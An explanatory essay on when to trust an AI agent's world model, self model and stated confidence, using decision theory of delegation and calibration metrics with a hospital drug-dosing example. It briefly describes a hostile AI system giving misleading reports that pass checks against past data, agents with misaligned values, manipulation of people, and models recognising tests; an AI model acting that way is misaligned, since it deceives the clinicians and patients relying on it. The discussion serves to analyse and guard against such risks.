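# When to trust an AI system's model of the world and of itself in high-stakes decisions

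## What does trusting an AI system's model of the world and of itself involve?

An AI system bases its decisions on a world model and a self model. Its *world model* is what it has learned about the states of its surroundings and how actions change them. Its *self model* covers its own knowledge, abilities, internal states and situation. Anyone who lets the system make an important decision relies on both models, and a mistake in either can lead to a bad decision even when the system's goals are exactly what its users want.

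### Language models and agents

Most of these systems rest on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train it on a vast body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, the weights, to improve its predictions. They then train it further on conversations and tasks. The weights normally stay fixed during use, but each input produces different *activations*, the intermediate numbers that the program computes, layer after layer, to get from the text to the prediction. Researchers with access to the program can read and alter the activations, so they can study more than the text it produces.

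An agent acts, observes the result, and uses that feedback to choose its next action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the prompts, calls tools such as a web browser or an ordering system, keeps track of progress, and runs the loop without a person steering each step. The same language model can order a drug in one harness and only read about it in another. Developers may write the harness long after training ends, in which case the system has to work out what it can do, which is part of its model of itself, from its instructions and experience.

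### Two senses of "world model"

Suppose a hospital runs such an agent on a ward, where it can read records and order drugs. One patient has a serious infection and receives gentamicin, an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys and can damage them. The agent has to judge how well the kidneys are working now and what another dose would do to them. Researchers use the term "world model" for whatever produces either judgement.

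*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) distinguishes two uses of a world model, understanding the present and predicting the future, and points out that they fail differently. A system with a compact, correct representation of the present can still render the future badly. A video generator that has lost track of something out of sight can be useless for choosing an action, even if the futures it produces look very realistic.

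*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives notation for both senses. In it, *s* is the true state of the surroundings, which the agent usually cannot see in full, and *h* is the history of everything the agent has observed and done. A representation of the present is a probability for each possible state given the history, p(*s* | *h*), which engineers call a belief state. A predictor of consequences gives a probability for each possible next observation *o* given the history and a candidate action *a*, p(*o* | *h*, *a*).

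Errors in an agent's predictor can lead to errors in its belief about the current state. To update its belief, an ideal agent first predicts how its last action changed the state, then reweighs the possibilities using the new observation. Suppose that yesterday the agent gave a 10% chance that a patient's kidneys were failing, and that overnight the drug it gave causes kidney failure in one in nine patients with healthy kidneys. Before any new test, the chance is 20%. A blood test then comes back abnormal, as it does for 90% of patients with failing kidneys and 10% of the others, which raises the chance to 69%. An agent whose predictor leaves out the drug's side effect starts from 10% instead, so it arrives at 50% even though it interprets the test correctly.

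To guide decisions, a predictor also has to represent what an action causes. Patients on a hospital's strongest antibiotic may die more often than others only because doctors reserve it for the sickest. A system that has learned only which events occur together would predict these deaths well but would be a poor guide to treating the patients.

A language model can learn either kind of world model without anyone building it in as a separate part. Zhu explains that if the training text contains sequences of observations and actions, learning to predict the next token includes learning which action tends to come next and which observation tends to follow it. Learning the first gives the model a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and learning the second gives it a predictor of consequences. Ordinary training on text does not guarantee that the predictor stays reliable for unfamiliar actions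 or over long periods.

### Four parts of the self model

A system's model of itself has to cover what it knows, what it can do, what is happening inside it, and what situation it is in. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tests for language models, includes questions that illustrate each of these.

To test knowledge, the model is given a hard question, answers it, and then states whether it knows how to solve it. It is scored on how often that statement fits the answer. To test ability, the model chooses whether thoughtful replies to someone's messages or charm, wit and beauty would be the more workable way to persuade them. To test awareness of its situation, the model reads a text and judges whether its answer would probably be used to evaluate its capabilities.

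Internal processes are harder to test. Li and colleagues have the model solve a problem that contains irrelevant conditions and then list the conditions it used. But they score the list against the conditions the problem requires, so a perfect list shows that the model can give a sensible account of a solution, not that it observed its own computation. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how language models monitor themselves, reserves the word "introspection" for knowledge that comes from internal states and that outside observers cannot access.

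A system can do well on one part and badly on another. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a model that tells familiar names from unfamiliar ones using a separate circuit, a group of connected components inside the network, without examining its own activations. The model can therefore be right about what it knows without observing its own internal processes.

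The same behaviour can also have several explanations. One test in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) tells the model to reply in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. A German reply is equally consistent with a system that represents what it is and one that has learned the stock answer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) criticises research on situational awareness in general for conflating calibration, memorisation, consistent behaviour and true self-modelling. A model may recognise a public test merely because the test was in its training text.

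On the ward, each kind of error leads to a different bad decision.

| Where the error lies | What the agent gets wrong | The bad decision |
|---|---|---|
| The present state | It takes yesterday's kidney result for today's | It orders a full dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing |
| What follows from an action | It sees that the kidneys are failing but predicts that they will recover within a day of stopping the drug | It puts off calling a kidney specialist |
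| What it knows | It treats a guess about the patient's second, experimental drug as knowledge | It combines the two drugs without asking a pharmacist |
| What it can do | It expects its command to stop the infusion pump, but the command only files a request | It does not alert a nurse, and the drip keeps running |
| What is happening inside it | It names the blood result as the basis for a dose that really came from a worked example in its instructions | The pharmacist confirms the blood result and approves the wrong dose |
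| What situation it is in | It takes the live ward for a training exercise | It tries out an order that it would never place for a real patient |

A fresh blood test would have prevented the first of these mistakes and none of the others.

### Advice, delegation and trust

The pharmacist in the table receives *advice*, because the agent proposes and a person decides the case. In *delegation*, the agent's choice takes effect without a person deciding the case. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, stresses that delegating also means handing over authority and settling who answers for the result. Whether an arrangement is advice or delegation depends on what people do, whatever the software's label. A pharmacist who approves several hundred orders an hour without reading them has delegated the decisions, even if every order carries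 a human signature.

Some delegation needs hardly any trust because anyone can easily check the result. Tomašev and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example. A drug order needs more trust because its result is visible only after the patient has had the drug. Whether it is rational to let a better-informed system decide such a case is a question for decision theory, but answering it requires a clear idea of what trust is.

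Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* adds that trust is usually a three-part relation, in which one party trusts another *to do* a particular thing. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025), a scheme for describing AI systems to their users, likewise always ties trustworthiness to a target task. For example, summarising medical records flawlessly is not enough to show that an agent can be trusted with drug doses.

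Philosophers writing about trust mostly have people in mind, and many hold that trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed. Someone who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it breaks, but not betrayed. By that standard, much of what engineers call trust in AI is reliance, which is the sense needed here. Philosophers also require a trustworthy party to be both competent and willing to do what it is trusted to do. The accuracy of an AI system's models of the world and of itself bears mainly on its competence.

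Trust is justified when good evidence supports it, and well-grounded when the system really is trustworthy. A hospital that has watched an agent place five thousand good orders may have justified trust in a system that will fail with next month's patients. Another hospital may trust a trustworthy system only because it likes the vendor. Its trust is well-grounded only by luck, and would continue if an update made the system worse. For this reason, researchers on automation call trust appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness causes it, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026). They test this by making a tool better or worse and measuring whether people's reliance on it changes to match.

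### What makes a decision high-stakes

Evidence that an AI system is trustworthy usually comes as an average, which can hide poor performance on a small group of cases. Suppose 2% of the ward agent's patients have failing kidneys, and the agent gets half of the orders for them wrong and all other orders right. It is right 99% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time for patients with failing kidneys. To use the 50% figure, someone first has to notice that a patient's kidneys are failing, and an agent with a wrong picture of the kidneys won't notice this.

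How much this matters depends on the stakes. *Low Stakes Alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines the easy case, a low-stakes setting, as one where people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system.

His formal version uses three quantities. The first, ρ, is the largest loss a single decision can cause if the system behaves as intended from then on. Damage that later decisions can repair adds little to ρ, so ρ measures lasting harm. The second, *k*, is the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from an outcome, and the third, *T*, is the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always behaves as intended, within a constant multiple of ρ*k*√*T*. The average loss per decision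 is then at most about ρ*k*/√*T*, which shrinks as *T* grows.

If the delay is ten decisions and we ignore the constant, the average loss after a million decisions is at most 1% of ρ. After a hundred decisions the limit is ρ, the loss from getting the worst possible result every time, so the limit guarantees nothing. Christiano can prove a limit of this form only for a mathematically simple class of training problems, but expects, based on an informal argument, that something similar holds for neural networks.

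The stakes of a decision are higher when it can do large harm, is hard to reverse, or offers few repetitions to learn from. These features need not occur together. A ward places thousands of gentamicin orders, so the hospital can learn from its mistakes, but the improvement doesn't help the patient who has already lost both kidneys. A decision to evacuate the hospital in a flood may come up only once, in which case there are no repeated outcomes to average.

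Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act draws on some of the same considerations. It requires the European Commission to weigh several criteria before adding a use to the list of high-risk ones, including the potential extent of the harm, whether a human can override the system, and how easily the outcome can be reversed. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Mundane acts can also be irreversible. Tomašev and colleagues mention sending an email and deleting a database.

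### Why a statement of confidence needs checking

Ideally, the agent would report when it was unsure. According to Liu and colleagues, doctors would want it to answer "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts, when key information about the patient is missing, or when the question lies outside the system's scope, so that the case goes to a clinician.

But a language model produces the sentence "I am 95% sure" the same way it produces the dose, by choosing one token after another. Training on human text teaches it how confident people sound, so it can sound suitably confident without any basis for that confidence. Its words may not match its internal uncertainty, and its internal uncertainty may not match how often it is right. Suppose the agent writes "95%" but arrives at the same dose in only twelve of twenty fresh attempts, and such doses turn out to be correct 70% of the time. A doctor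 reading the order sees only the 95%. According to Liu and colleagues, leading models still largely fail to express their internal uncertainty faithfully in words, although special prompts and training help.

An AI system's statement of confidence, including its answer to "are you sure?", relies on its self-model, in particular its picture of what it knows, so the statement can't show whether that picture is accurate. An independent check requires outcomes, such as how many of all the orders the agent marked "95%" were right.

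## When is it rational to let a better-informed system decide?

A person considering whether to hand over a decision is unsure both about the world and about what the system believes. Decision theorists treat the handover as a choice like any other. The person, whom economists call the principal, compares how well she expects to do if she chooses for herself with how well she expects to do if a better-informed party, the expert, chooses for her.

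### Valuing an expert

A *decision problem* is a set of options, each of which has a payoff in every possible state of the world. The principal has a probability for each state, written π. If she chooses alone, she takes the option with the highest expected payoff, the average of its payoffs weighted by π. She does not know the expert's probabilities, so the description of each state includes the probabilities the expert would have in it. If she delegates, the expert takes the option with the highest expected payoff according to its own probabilities in the actual state. The principal's expected payoff from delegating is the average of the payoffs from the expert's choices across all states, again weighted by π.

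Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's kidneys are failing and must choose between a low and a full dose. The right dose is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, so either choice has an expected value of 0. She thinks an AI agent would put the probability of kidney failure at 90% if the kidneys are failing and 20% if they are healthy. The agent would then choose correctly in both cases, so delegating is worth 1. If she instead thinks the agent would say 20% when the kidneys are failing and 80% when they are healthy, it would choose wrongly in both cases, and delegating is worth −1.

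*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) says that a principal *values* an expert when, in every decision problem, her expected utility from letting the expert choose is at least as high as from any option she could pick herself. What must she think of the expert's beliefs for this to hold?

One answer, known as Reflection, is that she should adopt the expert's probabilities once she learns them. The doctor's case shows that this is too strict. If she learns that the agent gives 90%, she can infer that the kidneys are failing and should move to 100%. She then disagrees with the agent but is still right to delegate. Reflection also rules out any expert that is unsure of its own beliefs, as an AI system with an imperfect self model may be. Once the principal learns the expert's beliefs, she is certain what they are but the expert is not, so their probabilities cannot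 fully match.

Dorst and colleagues replace Reflection with *total trust*. Let *X* be any quantity that has a value in each state, such as a kidney measurement or the payoff of an option. Write E(*X*) for the expert's estimate of it and Eπ for the principal's. She totally trusts the expert if, for every *X* and every threshold *t*,

Eπ(*X* | E(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

In words, if she learns that the expert expects *X* to be at least *t*, she also expects it to be at least *t*. The same then holds for "at most". Her estimate must be on the same side of the threshold as the expert's, but the two estimates can differ.

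Their theorem is that the principal values an expert if and only if she totally trusts it. Half of the proof turns any failure of trust into a decision problem where she expects to do worse by delegating. Suppose the principal would expect only 7 from some gamble after learning that the expert expects at least 10. Her options are the gamble and a sure sum just under 10, close enough that none of the expert's possible estimates falls between that sum and 10. If she delegates, the expert takes the gamble exactly when its estimate is at least 10, and in those cases she expects 7 instead of nearly 10. In all other cases she gets the sure sum, so she would do better to take the sure sum every time.

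The proof of the converse is short when the expert is certain of its own beliefs. Such an expert always expects its own choice to do at least as well as any given option, so its estimate of the difference in value between the two is never below 0. If the principal totally trusts the expert, she must also expect a difference of at least 0, so she does not expect to lose by delegating. The proof is longer for experts that are unsure of their own beliefs, but the result is the same.

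Total trust is hard to satisfy because it covers every quantity, so trusting the expert's probability for each separate claim is not enough. Dorst and colleagues give a case with three possible states, to which the principal assigns 17%, 56% and 27%. She trusts the expert in the required way about every claim about these states. But suppose a gamble pays 29, −3 or −13 in the three states, respectively. The expert will always accept the gamble, because it will expect to gain at least 0.3 whatever it turns out to believe, while the principal expects to lose 0.26.

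Valuing an expert is also equivalent to expecting its estimates to be more accurate than one's own by every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable here if people always expect their honest estimate to score best. A better score on one measure is not enough, as an example adapted from Dorst and colleagues shows. The principal gives an event a 40% chance. Half the time the expert gives it 90%, and it then happens in 80% of cases. The other half of the time the expert gives it 40%, and it never happens. The expert has a better Brier score (the mean squared difference between probability and outcome), at 0.165 against the principal's 0.24. But if a bet costs 85 cents and pays a dollar when the event happens, the principal would decline it, while the expert would accept it whenever it gives 90% and lose an average of 5 cents each time.

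### Trust on one subject

Total trust has a local version, which applies the same condition only to quantities within one subject. For example, a person can use a weather service's forecasts without trusting it about share prices.

*Local trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a forecaster who can give rain a probability of 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. The principal starts at 40%. If she learned that the forecaster's figure was at least 75%, she would move to 75%, but if she learned that it was exactly 75%, she would move only to 70%, because she thinks the forecaster is slightly overconfident there. Suppose she is offered a bet that breaks even if rain is 72% likely. If she relies on her own estimate of 40%, she declines and gets nothing. The forecaster would accept at 75% and at 100%, which together yield a gain on average, so delegating beats deciding alone. But she does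 better still if she hears the forecast before deciding, since she can decline the bet at exactly 75%.

For a principal who reasons well and has time to listen, getting advice is never worse than delegating, because she can always do what the expert would do and can sometimes correct its mistakes. Delegation therefore needs a justification beyond the expert's better information, such as that her time is better spent elsewhere, the decision must be made quickly, or she may use the advice badly.

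The theory of local trust is also less complete. Dorst and colleagues prove that trusting an expert about one quantity is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates of that quantity to be more accurate than one's own. They only conjecture that trusting an expert on a subject implies valuing the expert's decisions on it.

### When the expert wants something else

So far the expert has shared the principal's values. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and illustrates the effect with a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. The principal can open the box and receive what is inside, or leave it shut and receive 0. If she always opens it, she receives 2.00 on average. The expert is better informed because, before deciding, it learns one value that the box does not hold.

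An expert who shares the principal's values opens the box when the two remaining payoffs average more than 0. Now suppose the expert gets either 4 more or 3 less than the principal from an open box, with equal chances, and the principal cannot tell which.

| Value the expert rules out | Average of the other two | Same values | Shifted by +4 | Shifted by −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | opens | opens | opens |
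| 3 | 1.5 | opens | opens | leaves shut |
| 8 | −1 | leaves shut | opens | leaves shut |
| **Principal's expected payoff** | | **2.33** | **2.00** | **1.83** |

Delegating to the expert with the same values earns 14/6, or 2.33, which beats 2.00. The shifted expert earns her the average of 2.00 and 1.83, which is 23/12 or about 1.92, so delegation stops paying. With a shift of +4 the expert opens every box and its information goes to waste. With a shift of −3 it also leaves shut boxes that are worth 1.5 on average. (The gains in the state-by-state table that Herrmann and colleagues provide sum to 43/12 and not to the 32/12 they print, but their verdict against delegating stands.)

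A smaller difference in values would have done no harm here, because any shift between −1.5 and +1 leaves all three decisions unchanged and the principal still gets her 2.33. But if she hands over *every* possible decision, that includes whether to open the box that is certain to contain −0.25, and an expert with a shift of +0.5 would open it.

Herrmann and colleagues prove a general version of this point. *Universal delegation*, the willingness to hand over any problem, is rational only if the principal would agree with the expert's preferences once she knew its beliefs and values. Whenever she would then strictly prefer one option to another, the expert must strictly prefer it too. And whenever the expert finds one event more likely than another, she must find it at least as likely. If they disagree about even one pair of options, someone can construct a problem in which only that pair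 matters, and she would do worse by delegating it than by deciding herself. The proof assumes that the expert is certain of its own beliefs and values and that it could face any such problem.

A hospital that delegates antibiotic doses delegates only some of these problems. For such *context-specific delegation*, even values that lead to bad choices can be good enough. In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, a box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and the principal would leave it shut because opening it loses $12.50 on average. The expert can again rule out one amount, but it measures gains and losses by their square roots, so losing $400 counts only four times as much as gaining $25, and it opens some boxes that it should leave shut. Delegating to it still earns an average of $22.92 over the twelve possible cases, compared with $29.17 for an expert with the principal's values and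 nothing for the principal on her own.

She may also be unsure which kind of expert she has. For the first box, delegating is worthwhile if she thinks there is at least a 20% chance that the expert shares her values, and that otherwise it is the shifted expert. If the alternative is an expert that tries to make her lose, she would need to be at least 87.5% sure of shared values, because that expert would open the box only after ruling out the 8, and she would lose 0.33 on average.

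### Many decisions, and different ones

An organisation usually has to settle whether to delegate before it knows which cases will come up. Herrmann and colleagues work this out for gambles that one can accept or decline, where declining pays 0. A distribution μ describes how often each gamble turns up. A decision-maker can go wrong by accepting a gamble that loses or by declining one that would have won. The *loss* of a decision rule *D* is the average size of these errors:

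L(*D*) = Σ π(ω) ∫ |*g*(ω)| dμ(*g*),

where *g*(ω) is what gamble *g* pays in state ω, the sum runs over states, and the integral covers only the gambles that *D* gets wrong in that state. If the principal and the expert would face the same gambles, she should delegate when the expert's loss is no greater than her own. In the first box her loss is 1.67, against 1.33 for the expert with her values and 1.75 for the shifted one. Since the loss weights each error by its size and frequency, an expert can often disagree with her and still come out ahead.

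But the expert may not face the same gambles. Herrmann and colleagues use the word *reach* for the options and problems available to an agent. Suppose the principal meets three boxes equally often, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the last one shut and earns 0.67 per box. An expert with exactly her beliefs and values can also open two more, with average contents of 2.5 and 5. It earns 1.90 per box across the five, so she should delegate even though it is no better than her at judging a box.

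An AI agent's reach can equally be a reason not to delegate to it. The agent may be able to manipulate people in ways a human negotiator can't, or get into situations a person would never have entered. A hospital can narrow an agent's reach by removing one of its tools.

When reach differs, comparing losses is not enough, because one set of problems may be more lucrative than the other. Herrmann and colleagues therefore subtract gains from losses to get a net score. This score can distort the answer because it counts a missed gain as money lost, so expected payoff is the safer guide. In the $400 example, they add a $50 fee for the expert, and delegating still scores better, even though the fee turns an average gain of $22.92 into a loss and leaving the box shut costs nothing.

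The theory also takes the list of options as given, but in practice an AI system often draws it up. Following work on organisations by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that whoever controls the information and proposes the options holds the real authority, even if a manager still has to approve the decision. For example, if a system offers a doctor three treatments and leaves out a fourth, the doctor may choose carefully among the three without ever deciding about the fourth.

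### Do the assumptions hold?

These theorems assume that the expert has coherent probabilities and always maximises its expected payoff. Herrmann and colleagues concede that neural networks rarely behave this way, but argue that if universal delegation demands so much even with an ideal, transparent reasoner, opaque systems can only make it harder.

Capable language models come closer to the ideal than one might expect. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, one of which was whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions put answers in the right order 80% to 95%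 of the time. Weaker models did much worse. Whether a network really has beliefs is a separate question. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a looser standard that doesn't require exact maximisation and also admits agents whose choices are partly random or guard against the worst case.

Small models can fail to act on the probabilities they state. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for the probability of an event given some evidence. They then kept the evidence fixed and varied only the penalty for each error and the wording. The models made decisions that contradicted the probabilities they had just stated, and they also changed those probabilities when penalties were mentioned. Further training made them substantially more coherent, including in subject areas the training had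 not covered. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar gap between models' estimates and their actions in strategic games, even when the models had written the estimates out.

A system like this can have accurate beliefs and still make bad decisions, so total trust in its estimates does not justify delegating to it. The comparison of losses still applies, because it depends only on which gambles the system accepts, not on why it accepts them. This is a reason to test a system on its decisions as well as its stated probabilities.

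But the comparison needs μ, and a hospital that uses an agent on a new kind of patient may have little idea which cases will arise. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) study a principal who has no idea at all. In their model, the right action is a number between 0 and 1 that only the agent can see, and the agent always wants to go higher by an amount *b*. The principal wants to minimize the largest possible squared error. Her best fixed rule is to give the agent full discretion when *b* is at most 1/2, for a worst case of *b*², and otherwise to set the action at 1/2 herself, for a worst case of 1/4. A compromise between the two doesn't help, because any fixed rule that responds to the agent's information exposes her to its full bias in some state.

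Randomising helps. With *b* = 1/2, she can fix the action at 1/4 one time in three and otherwise let the agent choose anything between 1/2 and 1, which cuts the worst case from 1/4 to 3/16. The same kind of rule remains optimal if she knows only an upper limit on *b*. But few hospitals would randomise how much freedom an agent has over a patient's dose. Without randomising, they need some knowledge of the cases to do better than giving the agent full freedom or none.

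A different precaution is needed when the system's aims are unknown. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives an example in which 40% of patients need a risky treatment. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it and −1 for treating anyone else, so without further information it is best to treat nobody. An AI system sees a trait that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and reports what share of each group needs treatment. At best, the smaller group consists of exactly the patients who need treatment and the system reports this, for an average payoff of 0.4 across all patients. At worst, the smaller group is still exactly the patients who need treatment, but a hostile system reports that two-thirds of the larger group need it and nobody else does. That report agrees with the known total of 40%, so a check against past data would not catch it. The doctors treat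 the whole larger group, none of whom need it, for an average payoff of −0.6.

Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit how many patients the system can affect. If 25% of patients need treatment and the trait singles out only 1% of all patients, a hostile system can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. The same limit means that an honest system can help at most 1% of patients.

A principal who faces the same kind of decision many times could instead try both arrangements and keep the better one. Herrmann and colleagues simulated this with an algorithm that tracks the average payoff of each arrangement, adds a bonus for having had fewer trials, and favours the arrangement with the higher total. It reliably found the better arrangement when payoffs varied little, but learning is slow when they vary a lot. In the first box, delegating to the shifted expert lowers the average payoff by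 only 0.08 per decision, while single payoffs range from −5 to 8. The principal would need about 27,000 boxes under each arrangement before the gap between the averages was twice its standard error.

Trial and error would be unacceptable if each box were a patient. Herrmann and colleagues accept that it becomes less useful as the stakes rise, and recommend calculating the expected payoffs in advance for one-off or high-impact decisions. But those calculations depend on π, which includes the principal's opinion of the expert. A doctor can totally trust an unreliable agent, and under the theory she should then delegate to it.

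## How is stated confidence checked, and when can it be acted on?

To find out whether an agent deserves a doctor's trust, someone has to compare its stated confidence with actual outcomes. In a hypothetical example, an AI system handles 100 cases, and three forecasters each give a probability that the system is right in each case. The system gets 90% of the 50 easy cases right and 50% of the 50 hard ones. Forecaster A always gives 0.7. Forecaster B gives 0.9 for the easy cases and 0.5 for the hard ones, and forecaster C gives 0.99 and 0.9.

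### Measures of confidence

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for every value *v* that it gives, the system is right in a share *v* of those cases:

P(right | confidence = *v*) = *v*.

A and B pass. C fails because the system is right only 90% of the time when C gives 0.99, and only 50% of the time when C gives 0.9.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the size of the failure. The evaluator sorts the *N* cases into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence (conf) and the share of right answers (acc), and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases *n*:

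ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) |acc − conf|.

C's gaps are 0.09 and 0.40, so its ECE is 0.245. A and B both score a perfect 0, although A's figure gives no information about any individual case.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. In their survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) want a measure that barely changes when the forecasts barely change, but ECE can change sharply. Suppose A gave 0.7001 for easy cases and 0.6999 for hard ones. With one bin around 0.7, its ECE would still be 0, but with a bin for each value it would jump to 0.2. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) adds that data can confirm a low ECE only for forecasters whose figures take discrete values rather than varying smoothly.

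AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(*c*right > *c*wrong) + ½ P(*c*right = *c*wrong).

Pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. B gives the right answer more confidence in 1,125 pairs and the same confidence in 850. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.74. C puts the cases in the same order, so it also gets 0.74, because AUROC doesn't detect its overconfidence. A gets 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

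The Brier score responds to both kinds of fault. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*c* − *y*)².

The Brier score, (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, is a *proper scoring rule*: forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes *p* and states *c*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*², which equals (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) and is lowest when *c* = *p*. The absolute error |*c* − *y*| is not proper. It rewards exaggeration, because a forecaster who is 70% sure would expect an error of 0.42 from stating 0.7 but only 0.30 from stating 1.

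The Brier score doesn't distinguish between the causes of a poor score. B scores 0.17, the best possible for anyone who can tell only whether a case is easy or hard. A scores 0.04 worse because it doesn't distinguish easy cases from hard ones, and C scores 0.08 worse because it is overconfident. Gopalan and Hu point out that a poor score also doesn't show whether the forecaster is bad or the outcomes are hard to predict.

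The cause matters because users can often correct poor calibration themselves. Anyone with C's record can read its 0.99 as 0.9 and its 0.9 as 0.5, which makes C equivalent to B, but no relabelling can do this for A. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025), improving discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training. Even training may improve only calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that was rewarded for right answers and for a good Brier score. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise, because the model kept choosing among a few high confidence values whether or not its answer was right.

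Evaluators also have to compare confidence with the right outcome, which depends on whether the model states its confidence before or after answering. Suppose a model solves a problem in seven out of ten attempts. Before it starts reasoning, 0.7 is the correct figure for every attempt. Once it has an answer, its confidence should be higher for the seven correct answers than for the three wrong ones. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state both figures, checking the early one against the success rate over many attempts and the late one against the single answer. On mathematics problems, this cut a 7-billion-parameter model's ECE by 52.5% compared with the best method that used only one figure. The early figure helps a user decide whether to assign a task, and the late one helps them decide whether to use the result.

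### The threshold for acting

Suppose that acting on an answer gains *G* if the answer is right and loses *L* if it is wrong, and that not acting yields 0. With probability *p* of being right, acting has an expected payoff of *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is positive when

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

If *G* is 1 and *L* is 4, the threshold is 0.8. A's stated confidence never reaches it, so a user who relies on A never acts. A user who relies on B acts on the 50 easy cases, gaining 45 and losing 5 × 4 = 20. A user who relies on C acts on all the cases, gaining 70 and losing 30 × 4 = 120.

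| Forecaster | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Cases acted on | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 0.7) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| B (0.9 and 0.5) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 50 | +25 |
| C (0.99 and 0.9) | 0.245 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 100 | −50 |

The Brier score ranks the forecasters correctly in this example, but it doesn't always. Suppose two more calibrated forecasters, D and E, assess the same 100 cases. D gives a confidence of 0 to ten of the wrong answers and 0.78 to the other 90 cases. E gives 1 to twenty of the right answers and 0.625 to the other 80 cases. D has the better AUROC (0.67 against 0.64) and the better Brier score (0.16 against 0.19). But D earns nothing because none of its forecasts reaches the threshold of 0.8, while E earns 20. If *L* were 2, the threshold would be 0.67, and D would earn 30 against E's 20.

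Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that any proper scoring rule is a mixture of scores for single thresholds. The Brier score gives all thresholds from 0 to 1 the same weight, so a hospital that knows its costs should also calculate the payoff at its own threshold.

High stakes push the threshold for acting towards 1, where small errors in confidence can cause large losses. The rule for setting the threshold goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) applies it in reverse, so that a threshold of *t* corresponds to an error losing *t*/(1 − *t*) for each unit a correct action gains. The loss is 9 times the gain at a threshold of 90% and 99 times at 99%. Suppose a hospital's agent states 99.5% confidence but is right 98% of the time, and each correct action gains 1 unit. If an error loses 4 units, the overconfidence hardly matters, because the hospital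 still gains an average of 0.90 per action instead of the expected 0.98. If an error loses 99, the hospital expects to gain 0.5 per action but actually loses 1 on average. It would need several hundred outcomes to notice the difference.

### Who applies the threshold?

A hospital could tell the model how serious errors are and let it decide when to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes this for tests of language models, with the confidence threshold stated in the instructions. So far, models have followed such instructions poorly. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues told models that they would gain 1 point for a right answer and lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong one. The models answered nearly every question even at the highest penalties.

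The researchers then ignored the models' own decisions and applied the correct threshold to their stated confidence. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised all ten models' scores, but every score stayed below zero, so never answering would have been better. The models were badly overconfident on this exam, and applying a threshold doesn't correct the stated confidence.

A model can abstain often without following the stated threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with a stated threshold of 75%. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, however, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right. Applying the threshold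 externally to recalibrated confidence guaranteed that raising it never made the models answer more often. But when Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, this method did worse at 75% than offering the models "I abstain".

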